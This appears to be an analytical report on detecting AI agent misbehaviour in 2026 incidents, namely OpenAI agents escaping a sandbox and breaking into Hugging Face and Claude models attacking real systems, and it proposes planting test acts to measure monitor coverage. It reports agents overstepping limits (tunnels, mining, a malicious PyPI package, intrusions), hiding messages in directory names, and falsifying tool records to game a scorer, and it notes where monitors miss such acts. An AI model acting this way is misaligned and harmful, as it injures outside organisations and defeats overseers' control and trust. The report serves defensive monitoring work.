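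The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. When the violations recurred irregularly across several runs, they compared the firewall's timestamps with system telemetry and the training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent ran code, and the model's logs contained the tool calls that caused it. In one episode, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a protected network that lets an outside machine send commands back in. It had also diverted GPUs to cryptocurrency mining, although no task included instructions to do either.

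The team therefore discovered the behaviour through the network record and used the agent's logs to explain it. The logs alone had not alerted anyone. The mining calculations did not make a system call at each step, but mining also needs an outside connection, which the firewall recorded. A process record naming the program behind each connection would probably have shortened the search, because the team could have seen at once that the agent's tools had started the traffic.

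The researchers don't report how long the agent had been doing this before the first alert, or how long the matching took. The case is good evidence that a network monitor can expose unplanned activity, but not that it does so quickly.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran. Agents used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

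OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several earlier signs:

| Date | What someone noticed | Who examined it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents leaving each other messages on Artifactory and reaching the internet | An internal team | The activity continued |
| 27 June | An alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find services | On-call responders | They traced it to ExploitGym and advised that stopping the run was not required |
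| 5 July | An alert after Artifactory had stopped working | Incident responders | They took the server offline, revoked credentials and blocked the flaws they had found; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual calls to the system that manages identities and access rights | Incident responders | They stopped the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | Incident responders, then Hugging Face | The two companies linked the tests to the break-in |

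OpenAI took about nine days to connect its tests with the attack, counting from 11 July, when agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and was told they already had been.

The 27 June entry is the most informative. The responders had a network alert, traced it to the right evaluation, and correctly worked out that agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to move through the network. They already had the evidence and had understood much of it, so better coverage would not have helped. They lacked a rule requiring them to stop the run after such a finding. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

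The monitor's location affected whether it could record the agents' messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. On the main message board, the agents wrote their messages as the names of directories on the package server. A kernel monitor in an agent's container would have recorded connections to a permitted server, perhaps in unusual numbers, but the text was in the server's own storage, among some 20 million entries.

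The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of model time to analyse the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the researchers relied on AI agents to read most of them. The agents made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers expect that some errors remain.

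The researchers also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which a tool call did not match what had happened. The agents were trying out ways to mislead an automated scorer, and all the cases found were small tests that were easy to spot. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. The two accounts may refer to different runs or different logs. Either way, the mismatches are a strong reason to keep a separate process record, which could show that a program named in a transcript never started. That record would have to be on another machine, because some agents gained administrator rights over the virtual machine that contained their sandbox.

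The process record would still not have shown why the agents attacked. Wijk and colleagues conclude from the reasoning in the transcripts that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, but the same logins, downloads and commands would fit either motive.

### How the victim found the attack

Hugging Face noticed the break-in sooner. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company uses a language model to sort its security signals, and that linking several of these signals exposed the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after the first command. The company's records covered its own servers, where the agents' actions had their effects, so it could detect the attack without knowing anything about the agents.

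Hugging Face reconstructed the attack by matching its own logs with those from an outside code sandbox that the agents had taken over. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had encrypted many of their files and commands, but the investigators decoded most of them with the help of an openly available language model.

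The first command ran on Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists as one of the company's improvements that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that an alert had waited over the weekend, although the disclosure does not give the delay.

OpenAI is instead extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which it had used mainly for internal coding agents rather than for research tests like ExploitGym. It claims that its present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after learning what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate. The alert would also have helped only if it had led to a different decision from the one made on 27 June.

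### Anthropic's transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, found transcripts with possible internet access the same day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. The earliest incidents dated from April.

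The transcripts had existed for up to about three months when someone searched them, and finding the incidents took two days. The two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular, which ran the test environment, could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped.

This should have been an easy case for a network monitor. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, and Anthropic believed this, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Any successful outside connection from a supposedly sealed environment, even a harmless one, deserves an alert because it proves that the environment isn't sealed, so nobody has to judge the agent's intentions. In one run, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets, hundreds of times as many as the typical coding session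 described earlier contacted.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers, including one at a security company. The package sent that company's credentials to a collection point Claude had set up, and Claude used them to reach more of the company's systems. A monitor on Claude's machine could have recorded the upload and the later connections, but not the package running on other people's computers.

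Judging these runs depended on the model's reasoning, which system calls do not record. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. In a different test, a newer model realised that its target was real and stopped. The kernel could have recorded that the connections ended, but the record would have looked much the same if the agent had run out of time.

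### Missing records and unread ones

These cases contain only a few examples of activity that nobody recorded:

| What went wrong | Examples |
|---|---|
| No record existed | Parts of OpenAI's transcripts that container restarts had erased; the real actions behind some falsified tool calls, at least in the transcripts |
| A record existed, but nobody had examined it for this behaviour | Anthropic's transcripts from April onwards; ROME's logs before the firewall alerts |
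| Someone examined the evidence, but the activity went on | The messages that an OpenAI team noticed in May; the port sweep on 27 June |

Data from OpenAI's training runs belongs in the second row. It contained evidence that OpenAI's main model probed its surroundings more as training progressed, but OpenAI measured this trend only when it reviewed the old runs after the incident.

People discovered each of these cases through some record, so behaviour that left none could not appear on the list. The cases therefore can't show that missing records are rarely the problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, and the same bias applies to all of them. To find out how much a monitor misses, an observer has to start from acts already known to have happened.

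### Planting harmless test acts

Wijk and colleagues did something close to this to check their own data. They picked 100 messages at random from the message board's records and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This method can only find gaps in the transcripts, because a message missing from the board's records could not be picked.

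Planting the acts avoids this problem. OpenAI is adding automated tests of this general type to check whether its controls work. A company could do the same for a coding agent as follows:

1. Choose harmless acts for the behaviours in the first table. A test could read a dummy file outside the project, start a small program the task does not need, connect to a server the tester owns, add a comment to a test file, or keep a processor core busy for ten minutes. Include a few acts that the monitor will probably miss, such as a calculation on a GPU or an upload to a permitted service.
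2. Give each act a unique marker, such as a random file name or server name. Keep the list of markers and times with someone who does not read the alerts.
3. Insert the acts into replayed sessions by adding tool calls to the stored model replies. The harness then carries them out exactly as it would for a live agent, but no live model can notice them. To test for false statements, change a stored reply so that it claims a test run that never took place.
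4. Run the sessions in disposable containers at random times, including nights, weekends and busy builds. Send their records to the same place as those of live sessions.
5. Tell the people who handle alerts that tests take place, but not when. They should treat every alert as real until they have written down their decision, and only then ask whether it was a test.
6. After a fixed period, trace each act through the stored record, the alerts and the responders' notes. Record how long each stage took.

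Reasoning towards a goal is missing from this list because a tester can plant an act but not the reasoning behind it.

Suppose the company plants 100 acts, 20 each of five types, and gets these results:

| Stage | Acts that reached it | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out | 100 | |
| In the stored record | 96 | 4 |
| Flagged by a detector | 60 | 36 |
| Examined by a person | 52 | 8 |
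| Correct response within a day | 45 | 7 |

The overall share found is the product of the shares that pass each stage:

96/100 × 60/96 × 52/60 × 45/52 = 45%

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 55%. If the later stages stayed as they are, recording every act would raise the result only to about 47%. A detector that flagged 90% of the recorded acts would raise it to about 65%, so it is better to spend money on the detector, provided it doesn't produce more false alarms than the responders can handle.

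The report should give results for each type of act as well as the total, because a monitor that found every file read but no uploads to permitted services could have a respectable average and still miss the most harmful behaviour. Even if the company finds all 20 acts of one type, the true share missed could be as high as 14%. The company would need to find 59 out of 59 to show with 95% confidence that this share is below 5%.

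The report should also describe the planted acts in enough detail for readers to judge how closely they resemble real behaviour. A planted act is usually one or two events with an obvious marker, whereas OpenAI's agents spread their work over hundreds of runs and several days. The share found is therefore likely to be higher for planted acts than for a long, coordinated effort. A useful second round would split one act across several sessions and count it as found only if someone connects them all. For example, one session could write a file, a second could read it and a third could upload it.
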